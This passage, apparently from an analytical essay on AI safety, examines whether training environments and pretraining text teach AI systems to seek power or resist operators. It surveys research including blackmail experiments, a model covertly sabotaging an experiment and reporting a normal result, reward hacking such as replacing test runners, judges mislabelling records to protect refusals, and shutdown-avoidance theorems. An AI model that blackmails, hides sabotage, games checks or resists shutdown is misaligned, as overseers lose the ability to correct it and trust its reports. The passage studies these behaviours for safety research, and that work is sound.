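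Some automatic judges also set the tasks. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays commercial 3D games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. The agent first learns from recordings of people playing, and can then practise alone in a new game while the Gemini model gives it tasks and estimates how much reward its behaviour deserves. The next version trains on these attempts and improves at tasks that earlier versions failed. Gemini does two parts of an operator's job, giving instructions and judging results, but no one does the third, deciding whether the agent may continue. SIMA 2 also has a short memory and struggles with long tasks, so it could not learn much about a relationship that develops over weeks.

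### Training as an environment

If these environments lack people with authority over the learner, the training process itself is perhaps the best match. Developers are people whose opinion of the model matters, and they can stop a run, change the rewards, correct the model or replace it. Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can also make a model better at persuading raters.

Most of the developers' control doesn't enter the learner's return, though. Suppose a run has 10,000 episodes left. An honest answer earns 6 points, and a shortcut that fools the grader earns 10. Each time the learner uses the shortcut, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that developers notice and abandon the run. An agent that counted reward over the whole run would expect about 60,000 points from the remaining episodes, so by using the shortcut it would lose about 60 points on average to gain 4.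 It would answer honestly until roughly the last 500 episodes. An ordinary learner's return stops at the end of the episode, so training counts the gain of 4 but not the expected loss of 60, and reinforces the shortcut. If the developers do abandon the run, no further update occurs that could reflect the loss.

The process also fails the condition on observation. A model in training normally can't see the engineers' charts or hear their meetings, so it can't adapt its behaviour to what they are about to do. The engineers do respond to its behaviour, but after the episode has ended.

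The training process can still teach a model something about its operators in other ways. Developers who compare whole models and keep the best may favour one that behaves well when they check, as in the example of the model that blocked its switch only outside tests. Models also read about AI laboratories in their pretraining data. Some tasks could bring the developers' decisions inside the episode. For example, a model might run an experiment for an engineer who can approve more computing time, ask for changes or cancel the job. If the model earned reward only for finished experiments, it would benefit from predicting what the engineer would approve and making a good case. This environment would meet most of the conditions, but the engineer would control only the job, not whether the model continues to exist.

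### The environments compared

The table leaves out ASIWorld and YC-Bench, which, like Emergence World, run finished models without training them. "Stop or correct" includes removal by a rival, since a learner can lose reward that way too.

| Environment | Who can stop or correct the learner? | Who judges it? | Can anyone be persuaded? | Do resources last? | Does reward depend on these? | Real people? | Does the learner train there? |
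|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand, both versions | Rivals, for seconds | Nobody | No | No, though memory can last minutes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Melting Pot | Rivals, in some games | Players, in one game | Only by actions | Within a game | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neural MMO | Rivals, by killing it | Nobody | No | Until it dies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diplomacy, as Cicero played it | Rivals, by conquest | Other players | Yes | Within a game | Its score did | Yes | No |
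| Emergence World | Other agents, by vote | Other agents | Yes | For 15 days | No reward | No | No |
| EVE Online, offline copy | Depends on who else is there | Depends on who else is there | Depends on who else is there | Until a restart | Not announced | No | Not announced |
| Simulated offices and customers | Nobody with authority | Mostly a program | Sometimes | No | On the finished task | No | Yes, though the public ones are tests |
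| Model graders, as for Kimi K2 and SIMA 2 | Nobody | A language model | Yes, the grader | No | On the grade | No | Yes |
| The training process itself | Developers | Raters and graders | Yes | Only the model's weights | On ratings, not on being stopped | Yes | Yes |

The column for real people has the most "no" entries, in seven of the nine rows. The first column would have almost as many if it counted only parties with authority over the learner, because a rival who removes a player is a competitor without such authority. Emergence World's voters have that authority, but the models aren't trained there. Cicero dealt with real people after its training had finished. Developers are real people with authority over the learner, and they are present during training, but when they stop the learner, this doesn't lower the return of any episode.

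Much of the gap is due to the time human review takes. If an engineer took five minutes to review each episode, a million episodes would need about 83,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work. Developers could get round this as they do with ratings, by training a second model on records of when engineers approved, corrected or cancelled an agent's work. That model would then make the operator's decisions during training, so the environment would still contain no real people.

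## Learning about power from human text

Most of the environments in the last section lack people with authority over the learner, but the text that language models read in pretraining often describes people with authority over others. It covers bosses, prison wardens, elections, coups and machines with off switches. A model can better predict how a news report continues after "By noon the rebels held the airport and the television station" if it has some idea of why rebels want a television station. If a model can learn about power this way, perhaps its training environment needs none of the features in the table above.

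### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020, AI safety researchers debated the broader question of how much the training environment matters for general intelligence. Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, a generally intelligent learner would far outperform a narrow one in many environments, and ordinary training there would lead to general intelligence fairly directly. Under the "hard paths" hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most learners will get stuck with narrow skills unless their environment has particular features.

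The evidence for hard paths came mainly from games. Researchers had expected that a program would need general intelligence to master chess, Go or StarCraft, but the programs that mastered these games could do little else. Human evolution is weak evidence for easy paths, even though nobody designed our ancestors' surroundings to produce intelligence. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that their own surroundings were good enough, however rare such surroundings are.

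A thought experiment avoids part of this problem. Suppose other species had brains with as many neurons as ours, with no added weight or energy use, but kept their current bodies. If easy paths are common, many of these species should be doing mathematics after a hundred million years. Supporters of hard paths expect that few would, because most animals are too solitary to need language or can't handle tools.

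Features that may have helped humans include large groups, the extra calories in cooked meat, the need to coordinate while hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, the benefits of catching people who break norms, nimble fingers, speech and sharp senses. The list is speculative and incomplete, but more than half of these features involve dealing with other people.

A model that trains on text doesn't have to invent language, which is hard to evolve because speaking is useless without listeners who understand, and listening is useless without speakers. After OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for, one researcher who had found it plausible that designing the environment would be hard put more weight on the possibility that it wouldn't be too hard. A counterargument was that GPT-3 did well at language arguably without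 being able to reason, much as chess programs do well at chess. Language models can reason now, but partly because developers rewarded them for solving problems, so it remains unclear how far text alone would have taken them.

Learning about power may be easier than reaching general intelligence from text. The people who wrote the text had bosses, owed money and lived through elections, and they recorded what happened. A model can learn from those records without going through the events itself.

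### Two questions for a chatbot

Leading language models easily answer Carlsmith's two test questions, about gaining computing power and resisting shutdown. They typically say that a system with more computing power could run more copies of itself or work on a problem for longer, and that somebody would have to pay for the extra computing power. They also typically say that people would probably notice a system resisting shutdown, cut off its access and retrain or replace it.

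A model's fluent answers about power could still be recitation. An examiner could test this by changing the facts of a case and checking whether the model's predictions change with them. For example, if the system runs on a customer's laptop, its developer may not notice anything for weeks, and if the operator has a backup, deleting one copy achieves little. A model that adjusts its answers correctly over many such cases has learned something general about what power leads to, and it could have learned this from text.

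The model has to answer only about as well as people can, which for the second question is not very well. Text about strikes, prison breaks and sacked ministers describes real events, but text about machines that resist being switched off was nearly all fiction until recently. A model trained on that text may be able to predict how such stories usually go but not what would really happen.

A model can answer questions about power well without being strategically aware, because a strategically aware system must also use its knowledge in making plans. A chess commentator can explain why a sacrifice worked and then miss the same sacrifice in his own game. Carlsmith makes a similar point about language models that only predict text. Such a model might write an excellent business plan when prompted, but it isn't choosing its words to make the business succeed.

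In 2023, Carlsmith pointed out that pretraining data contains a great deal about machine learning, including how developers train language models and what they reward. Developers could filter this out, but they don't by default, and a capable model might infer what they had removed. He was less sure that a model would learn which of these facts apply to itself. To illustrate the difficulty, he wrote a sentence addressed to any language model that might be learning to predict it, with invented details about which company was training the model and on which server. A model that read the sentence in pretraining would have had no obvious way to tell whether to believe it.

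Carlsmith expects systems to get much of the missing information when people use them. An assistant that reads its user's email, keeps a calendar and can search the web will find out who it works for and what it is, even without any reward for doing so, because the information is in what it reads. He also doubts that a system needs to know its exact circumstances before it can start planning around its training.

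### When the knowledge was needed

Anthropic's 2025 experiments on what it called agentic misalignment tested whether models would act on such knowledge. Claude 4's blackmail threat, mentioned earlier, came from these experiments. In one version, a model handled email at a simulated company and had instructions to serve American interests. The company's leaders had approved a plan to wipe the model, and Kyle, the executive whose affair the model threatened to reveal, was to carry it out. The model could send messages but had no access to the company's technical systems.

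Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short summary of its later work on the problem. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that in the 2025 experiments, models from several developers took harmful actions, in scenarios that covered corporate espionage and murder as well as blackmail.

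The emails didn't explain that a person might protect a secret by reversing a decision, so the model must have learned this somewhere else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of the later work, quotes written reasoning that follows the argument that power helps with almost any goal. The model observes that being decommissioned would end its ability to pursue its goal and concludes, "I need to take action to prevent this." It then picks the affair as the most effective means.

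Kutasov and colleagues also show the reasoning of a model after further training on examples of an AI advising people on ethical dilemmas. This model considers the same threat. It also predicts that telling the company's leaders about the affair might cause delays, and notes that a colleague has already tried ordinary persuasion and failed. It then decides to comply because the company made the decision properly. Both models knew about the same things and used that knowledge to plan, so the further training seems to have changed what the model was willing to do.

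The blackmail has since disappeared from Anthropic's own tests, on which every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Some of that improvement is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero by training on similar scenarios but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

Lynch and colleagues tested newer models for new failures. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company, and the project's leaders have overruled its objection that an experiment might harm an AI system. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In 20 runs each, 11 other models produced only one more case of hidden interference in total, although most of them sometimes intervened openly.

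In one run, Gemini reasoned that cancelling the experiment would alert the team, who would start it again. Instead, it made a less visible change that left the experiment running with no effect, and reported a normal result. Its prediction of how its operators would react determined which action it took. The rates are less informative than the reasoning, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trying it on a few models, including Gemini, until they found failures.

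### Planning or playing a part

Critics doubt that the models in these tests were planning at all, and Kutasov and colleagues partly agree. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on its pretraining text for how an AI would behave. Its safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chats, with no examples of an AI using tools to do a job, so it had little else to guide it. In a related test where an AI could sabotage a rival's cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

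Kutasov and colleagues think reward did not teach Claude to behave this way, partly because the misbehaviour became rarer as reward training went on. But that experiment used training tasks chosen to make the model less harmful, so it is weak evidence about tasks that reward a model only for getting a job done. Training on such tasks could explain why some models resist shutdown in the middle of a task.

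Other researchers question whether a model in such a test takes the situation to be real. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares a model that lies in a scripted scenario to an actor, who says false things on stage but deceives nobody. It also reports that larger and newer models, when asked how plausible they found the scenarios in MASK, a set of prompts that others have used to test for deception, found most of them unconvincing. The blackmail scenario was dramatic on purpose. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told a journalist that the aim was to have "something to describe to policymakers", a remark quoted on the blog of the software developer Willison (2026).

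*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Nim seemed to form sentences until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded the sessions and found that trainers were unintentionally cueing him. An inbox that contains one threat and one secret could cue a model in much the same way. Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, call for control conditions and fewer anecdotes. But they point out that pretraining text contains the schemes people use to deceive others and gain power, and they think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and adapt these.

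In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the written reasoning of four openly available models in the blackmail scenario. They took 20 examples per model that ended in blackmail, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model continue from that point 100 times. They repeated this until the idea in the sentence stayed out of the reasoning, then measured how much the final decisions changed. Removing statements about self-preservation, such as that the model's survival came first, made almost no difference. From a baseline of 50%, an effect of the size they measured would change the probability of blackmail by about two to four percentage points. Removing sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, had a larger effect.

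This counts against the idea that the models blackmailed Kyle because they wanted to survive, at least judging by their written reasoning. It doesn't tell us whether they were planning or telling a story, since a character in a thriller also makes plans. We could test the two explanations by changing the facts but keeping the drama. If Kyle's wife already knew about the affair, a planner would drop the threat because it could no longer work, while a model continuing a thriller might make it anyway.

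Lynch and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a much less dramatic setting. They gave models records in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In the standard version, the prompt said developers would use records with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. In the reversed version, the prompt said they would use records labelled "compliant" for this purpose.

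| Judge | Wrong labels when the true label would train refusals away | Wrong labels when the false label would train refusals away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The records and the correct answers were the same in both versions, so the models must have been responding to the predicted effect of their labels on training. Some did so even when they could decline to give a label. Opus 4.8, for example, still gave the wrong label in 16.7 percent of cases in the standard version.

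This is better evidence of planning than the blackmail, because the models changed their behaviour when only the consequences changed. It has two weaknesses for this question. The prompt stated the consequence, so the models needed little prior knowledge about training. Lynch and colleagues also chose records that involved causes Claude models tend to defend. Four judge models from other developers gave wrong labels in only 1 to 14 percent of cases in the standard version, but they might have behaved differently if the records had involved something they were trained to protect.

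Even if a model was playing a part in the blackmail tests, it had learned from text what it needed to know to play that part. A novelist who has never blackmailed anyone still has to understand blackmail to write a convincing blackmailer. The role-playing explanation does cast doubt on whether the model would do the same in an ordinary office with no secret in the inbox.

### Changing what the model reads

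If expectations from text shape what an AI does, changing the text should change its behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a fairly small language model (6.9 billion weights) on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The versions differed only in their training text about AI. For one version, the researchers removed most text about AI and about sinister machine characters such as HAL 9000. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added invented articles, lectures and stories in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well. The additions made up about 1 percent of the training data.

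The test consisted of short scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. One was what a developer would want. The other would help an AI achieve many different goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. In one scenario, the AI could design its successor to share its own values and hide this from the people checking.

Each version then went through the same further training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of questions on which the models chose the bad action, before and after that training. In the last column, the prompt also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

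| What the model read about AI | Before further training | After | After, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AI behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Good AI behaviour added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Bad AI behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Good AI behaviour added only at the end | 1% | 15% | 9% |

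A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so we can learn little from the difference between 45 and 51 percent before further training. The results far from 50 percent are more convincing. Training on text about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of bad choices by 36 points, and 22 of those points remained after further training. Removing text about AI had a smaller effect of 14 points, and only 4 remained.

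Tice and colleagues also tested scenarios drawn from textbooks, which none of the added documents covered. On these, documents about good behaviour cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent, while documents about bad behaviour made no difference unless the researchers added them late.

Contrary to what the researchers expected, models that had read about bad behaviour throughout chose the bad action less often after further training than models that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise bad behaviour early may make a model easier to train out of it. When the bad examples came at the very end, however, the model behaved worse than the one that had read ordinary text.

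The contents of the documents matter as much as the scores for learning about power. The accounts of good behaviour often described an AI that considered the harmful option and explained why it rejected it. A model could therefore learn from either set of documents that an AI might resist shutdown or deceive its overseers, and what it would gain by doing so, although the sets differed in what the AI did next. Text can thus teach the same knowledge alongside opposite dispositions.

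The kind of text also matters, though researchers disagree about how. Tice and colleagues found that old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, were much less effective than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Kutasov and colleagues, who added invented documents to the training of much more capable models, had more success with fiction. Stories about AI systems that behaved well reduced bad behaviour even though the stories weren't about blackmail, and a large mixture of stories and documents about the company's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Their stories also explained why the characters acted as they did. Either those explanations or the size of the models might account for the difference between the two studies.

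Choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a plan, and Tice and colleagues say their models couldn't have managed long tasks with tools. Their further training also left out learning by reward on problems with checkable answers, which developers now use heavily. The best evidence that the effects of text survive training by reward comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the benefits of their documents lasted. But their reward training used harmlessness tasks, which also limits their argument about blackmail.

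### What reward would still have to add

Text can teach the general part of all five lessons about people, though it covers some better than others. It probably covers persuasion and control of resources best, because people have written so much about what happened when someone flattered a king or bought up all the grain.

Shutdown is harder to learn about from human experience, because the usual comparisons, losing a job and dying, can mislead. A worker who loses her job can look for another and a dead person can't come back, whereas a model might be switched off and restarted the next day from the same weights, with or without a record of what it was doing. Technical papers describe this, but a model would also have read many stories in which being switched off is death.

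Text is least useful for learning facts about a particular situation. A model can learn from text what a manager is, but not whether the person now writing to it is one. The models that stopped for fake shutdown orders and ignored real ones had been trained on plenty of text about authority. Similarly, a model may learn from text that developers check a sample of its work, but not how large the sample is or what the reviewers tend to miss. It can get some of these facts from its prompt or by asking. It can learn others only from experience, as the programming models in Wen and colleagues' study did when they learned to write faulty programs that passed people's simple checks.

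Reward can also make a model more likely to use what it knows, and the six conditions described earlier still apply. But a model that already knows about power from human text needs much less from its environment, because it is likely to try the relevant actions sooner. In a simulated office where a manager sometimes cancels projects, a model that has read about offices may write a reassuring report in its first week, and a few rewards could be enough to make this a habit. The habit may or may not carry over to other settings.

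Removing the manager from the office would remove that reward, but not what the model had already learned about managers from text. To keep a language model from learning about power over people, developers would also have to remove history, news, law and most novels from its pretraining data. Tice and colleagues left all of that in and removed only text about AI and hostile non-human characters, and their filter still caught about 9 percent of the main training data.

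## Whether lessons learned in analogous form carry over

A developer who removes the manager from a simulated office may leave in place other things that act like a manager in some respect, such as a timeout that ends a job, a script that passes or fails the work, or a limited allowance of web searches. The learner could deal with all of these without meeting a person who has authority over it. If a lesson from the timeout carried over to people, an environment without operators could still train a learner to resist an operator.

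### Same structure, different surface

An analogue has the structure of a power relation over humans, but without the humans or the usual words for it. As far as reward is concerned, that structure consists of P(o | s, a), the probability of response o when the learner takes action a in state s, and R(s, a, o), the return that follows. Two situations have the same structure if we can pair up their states, actions and outcomes so that these quantities match. The surface is everything else, including names, screens and whether the other party is a person.

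In the ten-step task, an operator ended half of the episodes after step 3. The operator could be replaced with a server that drops the connection after step 3 half of the time, and the learner could spend step 1 on a command that keeps the connection open. Using the command would return 9 points and working from step 1 would return 6.5 on average, the same as blocking the switch and working did in the original task. The incentive to learn prevention would therefore be the same in both tasks.

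Most analogues match a human relation only in part. The table gives one for each of the five lessons about people.

| In the analogue | With people | What they share | What the analogue leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle that ends the task, such as a dropped connection | An off-switch | It cuts off later reward, and the learner can prevent it | A reason for stopping, and a response to being blocked |
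| An automatic grader | An overseer | It checks part of the work, and its verdict sets the reward | Suspicion, and memory of earlier tricks |
| A tool budget that the learner can hoard | Money and other resources | Having more now allows more later | Other people who need what the learner holds |
| Access settings on a file | An operator's authority | Some commands take effect and others don't | The right to delegate authority or take it back |
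| Search terms that bring up better results | Persuasion | The wording changes the outcome | Beliefs, which a person can revise |

A server does not notice that the learner has kept the connection open, but an operator who is blocked from shutting the learner down might phone a colleague or cut the power. So even if the lesson carried over, the learner might tend to prevent shutdown without knowing how people respond.

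The same is true of the tool budget. If a search is worth 1 point on today's task and 2 points on tomorrow's, a learner with 20 searches should save them all. Doing so teaches it that resources keep their value, but gives it no influence over anyone, because nobody else needs its searches.

### Rules that fit the same training

The learner with the unreliable server could earn its 9 points by following very different rules. It might simply type the keep-alive command at step 1. It might clear away whatever stands between it and a finished task. Or it might have learned the general rule that some events end its chances of further reward, and that it should prevent them when doing so loses less reward than the event would. Its score on the server doesn't show which rule it learned, but the rules would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

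| Rule | The command has a new name | An operator stops the work halfway | An operator cancels the task, but staying on would bring other paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type the keep-alive command | Types the old name | Stops | Stops |
| Clear away obstacles to finishing | Finds the new command | Resists | Stops |
| Prevent whatever would end future reward | Finds the new command | Resists | Resists |

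A local habit would only help the learner handle that server. A lesson about power carries over only if the learner has learned the general relation and recognises an operator's message as a case of it. Language models already have some of the knowledge needed to recognise this, since they have read that dropped connections and stop orders both end work. The middle rule requires no understanding of power, yet it would produce much of the resistance that Schlatter and colleagues found. The rule also fits the ShutdownMod tests, in which models complied most often when the task had been cancelled.

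Varying surface details during training makes the local habit earn less. Suppose the command has one of 20 names in each episode and the learner has to find the right one on the screen. A learner that always types the same name succeeds once in 20 episodes. It earns 9 points when it succeeds and 5.5 when it fails, which averages about 5.7, less than the 6.5 it would earn by ignoring the command. A learner that reads the name still earns 9. But this variation doesn't help the developer tell the other two rules apart, since both lead to reading the name.

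### When many goals fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, turn this problem into a mathematical argument about shutdown. They assume that a trained agent has learned some goal, represented as a reward for each state. The goals consistent with its training, which they call the training-compatible goal set, are those under which the agent's trained choices are the best ones in the states it visited during training.

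One example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's rewards equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Training did not test the rewards a goal assigns to states the agent never visited, so swapping those rewards between states produces another goal that fits the training just as well. Suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or continue to other unfamiliar states, some of which it can revisit repeatedly. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for being shut down once, because the episode then ends, while the other rewards can recur.

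Suppose the agent can shut down or settle in one of three rooms, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under one goal, shutdown is worth 50 points, and the rooms give 1, 2 and 3 points per step. Staying in a room multiplies its reward by 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the rooms are worth 10, 20 and 30, and the agent shuts down. If we swap the 50 points with the first room's 1 point, that room is worth 500 and shutdown is worth 1, so the agent stays on. Swapping with either of the other rooms also makes the agent stay on. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least three distinct counterparts that favour staying on. With n such rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

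If training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 75 percent in this example, and at least 99 percent if there are 99 rooms.

A more short-sighted agent has fewer rooms that count towards n, because the exchange argument requires a multiplier above 1. For a room that takes ten steps to reach, the multiplier is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which is about 3.9 at γ = 0.9 but 0.7 at γ = 0.8.

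Counting the shutdown reward only once also makes a large difference. If the rewards of the off state and the three rooms are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the rooms are one step away, shutdown is best for only one goal in 4,000 at γ = 0.9. It would be best for one goal in four if the off state gave its reward at every step, as a room does. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. With a penalty for each step, an agent can do better by ending the episode early, as the models that walked into the water on Çağatan and Zhao's island did.

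Thorstad disputes the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time and could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. The number of bad options barely affects the chance that a decent person walks away, because experience with other people's property has already taught them what to do. Similarly, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Models learn to represent features such as theft and danger and apply them to new cases, so their training constrains what they do in states they have never visited.

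This objection is convincing as a criticism of the theorem, at least for language models. Thorstad concedes a related worry, that current training may give models too little experience of shutdown requests. But if models generalise from features, as they would in treating an albino snake as somebody's pet, they can generalise bad lessons too. A model that learned to get around timeouts, paywalls and broken tools might treat an operator's stop message as one more obstacle.

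The theorem and the worry about analogues rely on opposite assumptions. If every compatible goal were equally likely, training on a dropped connection could not teach the agent any lesson, good or bad, about an operator. Lessons carry over only if training favours some goals over others in new situations. The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows what each choice in the new situation leads to. It gives a reason the agent might act on that knowledge but doesn't explain how the agent would acquire it.

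### Cheating that spreads

Experiments on carry-over use two training methods, which can have very different effects. Fine-tuning on examples gives a model answers, usually written by someone else, and makes those answers more probable. Learning by reward scores answers the model produces itself.

The difference between learning from reward and learning from examples matters most for actions the model rarely takes. In the switch task, where a single weight set the probability q of blocking, reward changed that weight by an average of q(1 − q)(7p − 1). An example of blocking would change it by 1 − q. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the change is about 0.0025 from reward and 0.999 from an example. Examples can therefore quickly teach behaviour that the model would almost never have tried. The model may also learn from them what kind of character would give such answers.

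*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on over a thousand examples of an assistant reward hacking on small, harmless tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designer didn't intend. For example, a prompt might ask for a thank-you note and mention that the grader will count words like "grateful", and the assistant would fill the note with them. The trained models cheated on new kinds of task, chose less knowledgeable graders and wrote reward functions that gave the models high scores. GPT-4.1 also fantasised about dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to evade shutdown.

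Choosing a less knowledgeable grader looks like a lesson about oversight that carried over. Resistance to shutdown is harder to explain that way, because a model that had worked out how shutdown affects its score would have no reason to recommend poison as well. It seems more likely that the examples of cheating made GPT-4.1 act like a generally bad character, and that it had learned in pretraining that such characters resist being switched off.

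In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat, either through invented documents or in its prompt, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding malicious aims in about half of its answers. When given work on the research project's code, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

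This sabotage is closer to the lesson about overseers, because the model acted against people's ability to check its work. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The actions and rewards were the same in both cases, so the spread depended partly on how the model understood the cheating, not only on the structure of the environment. An analogue might therefore carry over if the model sees its actions as defying people, but have little effect if it sees them as part of a game.

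Later experiments on openly available models found that cheating spread less to other misbehaviour. In one attempt to reproduce the result, four such models learned to cheat fairly reliably when their prompts described the cheats. Even in the most misaligned of these runs, the average rate of misbehaviour was only about 4 to 6 percent, mostly from two tests in which a model could disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. Runs that taught the cheats through invented documents varied widely, and in one the model framed the colleague in up to 65 percent of cases. The researchers also tried telling the models that cheating was acceptable, but the results were too noisy to show whether this helped.

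Another team trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding tasks without telling them about any cheats. GPT-OSS learned, for example, to replace the program that ran its tests with one that always reported success. Cheating spread to tasks outside the training set. In one, a model could finish a calculation sooner by taking more processors than it was allowed. Cheating on this task rose steadily over training, but it also took other forms, mainly doing long calculations in advance and reusing the results once the timer was running. Scores on six tests of broader misbehaviour, including sabotage and helping malicious people, stayed near zero, apart from some disruption of a monitor that Kimi had shown before training. In a maze where the models could change the reward by editing a file, they usually didn't look for the file, but they exploited it the few times they found it.

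The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. Cheating carried over to similar tasks, but the models did not search the maze, which a model with a general drive to collect reward should have done.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found a similar limit in GPT-OSS 20b. They trained the model with rewards in coding environments where it could cheat, then tested it on coding problems that it could solve only by cheating. It cheated on 38 percent of one set of problems, up from 3 percent before training, while extreme misbehaviour elsewhere stayed near zero. On a version of the blackmail tests, the trained models took harmful actions slightly more often.

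In their other experiment, the learned behaviour stayed close to the form used in training. The researchers rewarded the same model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised it for answering the plain versions. Its rate of harmful answers to the maths versions rose from 8 to 82 percent. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code but barely changed for those rewritten as stories. The penalty taught the model to keep the behaviour narrow, so the experiment can't show how far the behaviour would have spread without the penalty. It does show that a test with requests in the wrong form could miss almost all of what a model had learned.

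In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. In one of these, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on tasks with easily gamed rewards and found that it occasionally went on to tamper with its own reward. Uuk and colleagues call the evidence for reward hacking and self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that studies point towards these properties but have significant flaws. None of the 19 did well on whether its findings would hold in real use, which matters especially here because the analogue argument depends on lessons carrying over to real people.

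### Ordinary data with unexpected effects

A model may start to resist shutdown after training on something that looks nothing like an off-switch. Researchers already knew of a few cases where training changed a model's behavior in unexpected ways. For instance, training on outdated bird names can make a model answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a dataset about business skills had made the model less honest.

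*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for these cases. The researchers chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and encouraging drunk driving. Their programs produced sets of about 150 questions and answers and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each. The researchers kept a dataset if the behaviour became more common than in the original model and a stronger judge confirmed the change. Most of the search also favoured datasets that looked ordinary and whose effects were hard to predict.

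Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 passed. When the researchers fine-tuned five other models on these, 72 percent of the datasets raised the rate of the behaviour in all five. The most surprising effects carried over less often. Among datasets whose effect none of the three AI auditors had predicted, 53 percent worked in all five models, compared with 84 percent of those whose effect every auditor had predicted.

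People were poor at spotting the effects. In a test, 21 machine-learning researchers read samples from a dataset and chose one of the eight behaviours. In 63 percent of cases, they chose a behaviour that the dataset caused. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, because many datasets caused more than one behaviour. A leading AI model scored 86 percent.

Resisting shutdown was a particularly common side effect. Two-thirds of the 64 datasets in that test caused it, including many the search had built to cause something else. Ye and colleagues think this happened because fine-tuning made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with a disclaimer or a standard refusal. A model that starts answering such questions can say it would resist without having learned anything about the consequences of resisting.

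The study therefore gives little support to the idea that the structure of a power relation carries over, because its datasets didn't have that structure. The search was designed to find unusual data, so the 6,575 successes can't be used to estimate how often a developer's own data would have such effects. The increases were often modest, some disappeared when the researchers trained again on the same data, and every test was a single answer in conversation. The finding is more useful as a warning to anyone who trains a model in an analogue and then tests it on shutdown, because a rise in resistance could be a general side effect of further training. The rise needs to be compared with the effect of training on similar tasks without the power relation.

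### Lessons that stay where the learner met them

Game-playing agents, such as the chess and Go programs and the CoinRun agent, give the simplest evidence that lessons can stay narrow. DeepMind's XLand agents coped with unfamiliar games, but each game took place in a similar small 3D world with similar controls, so their success gives little reason to expect a lesson to carry over from a game to a conversation with an operator. The proposal to raise agents in competition and then move them to safer tasks relies on the lessons from competition fading.

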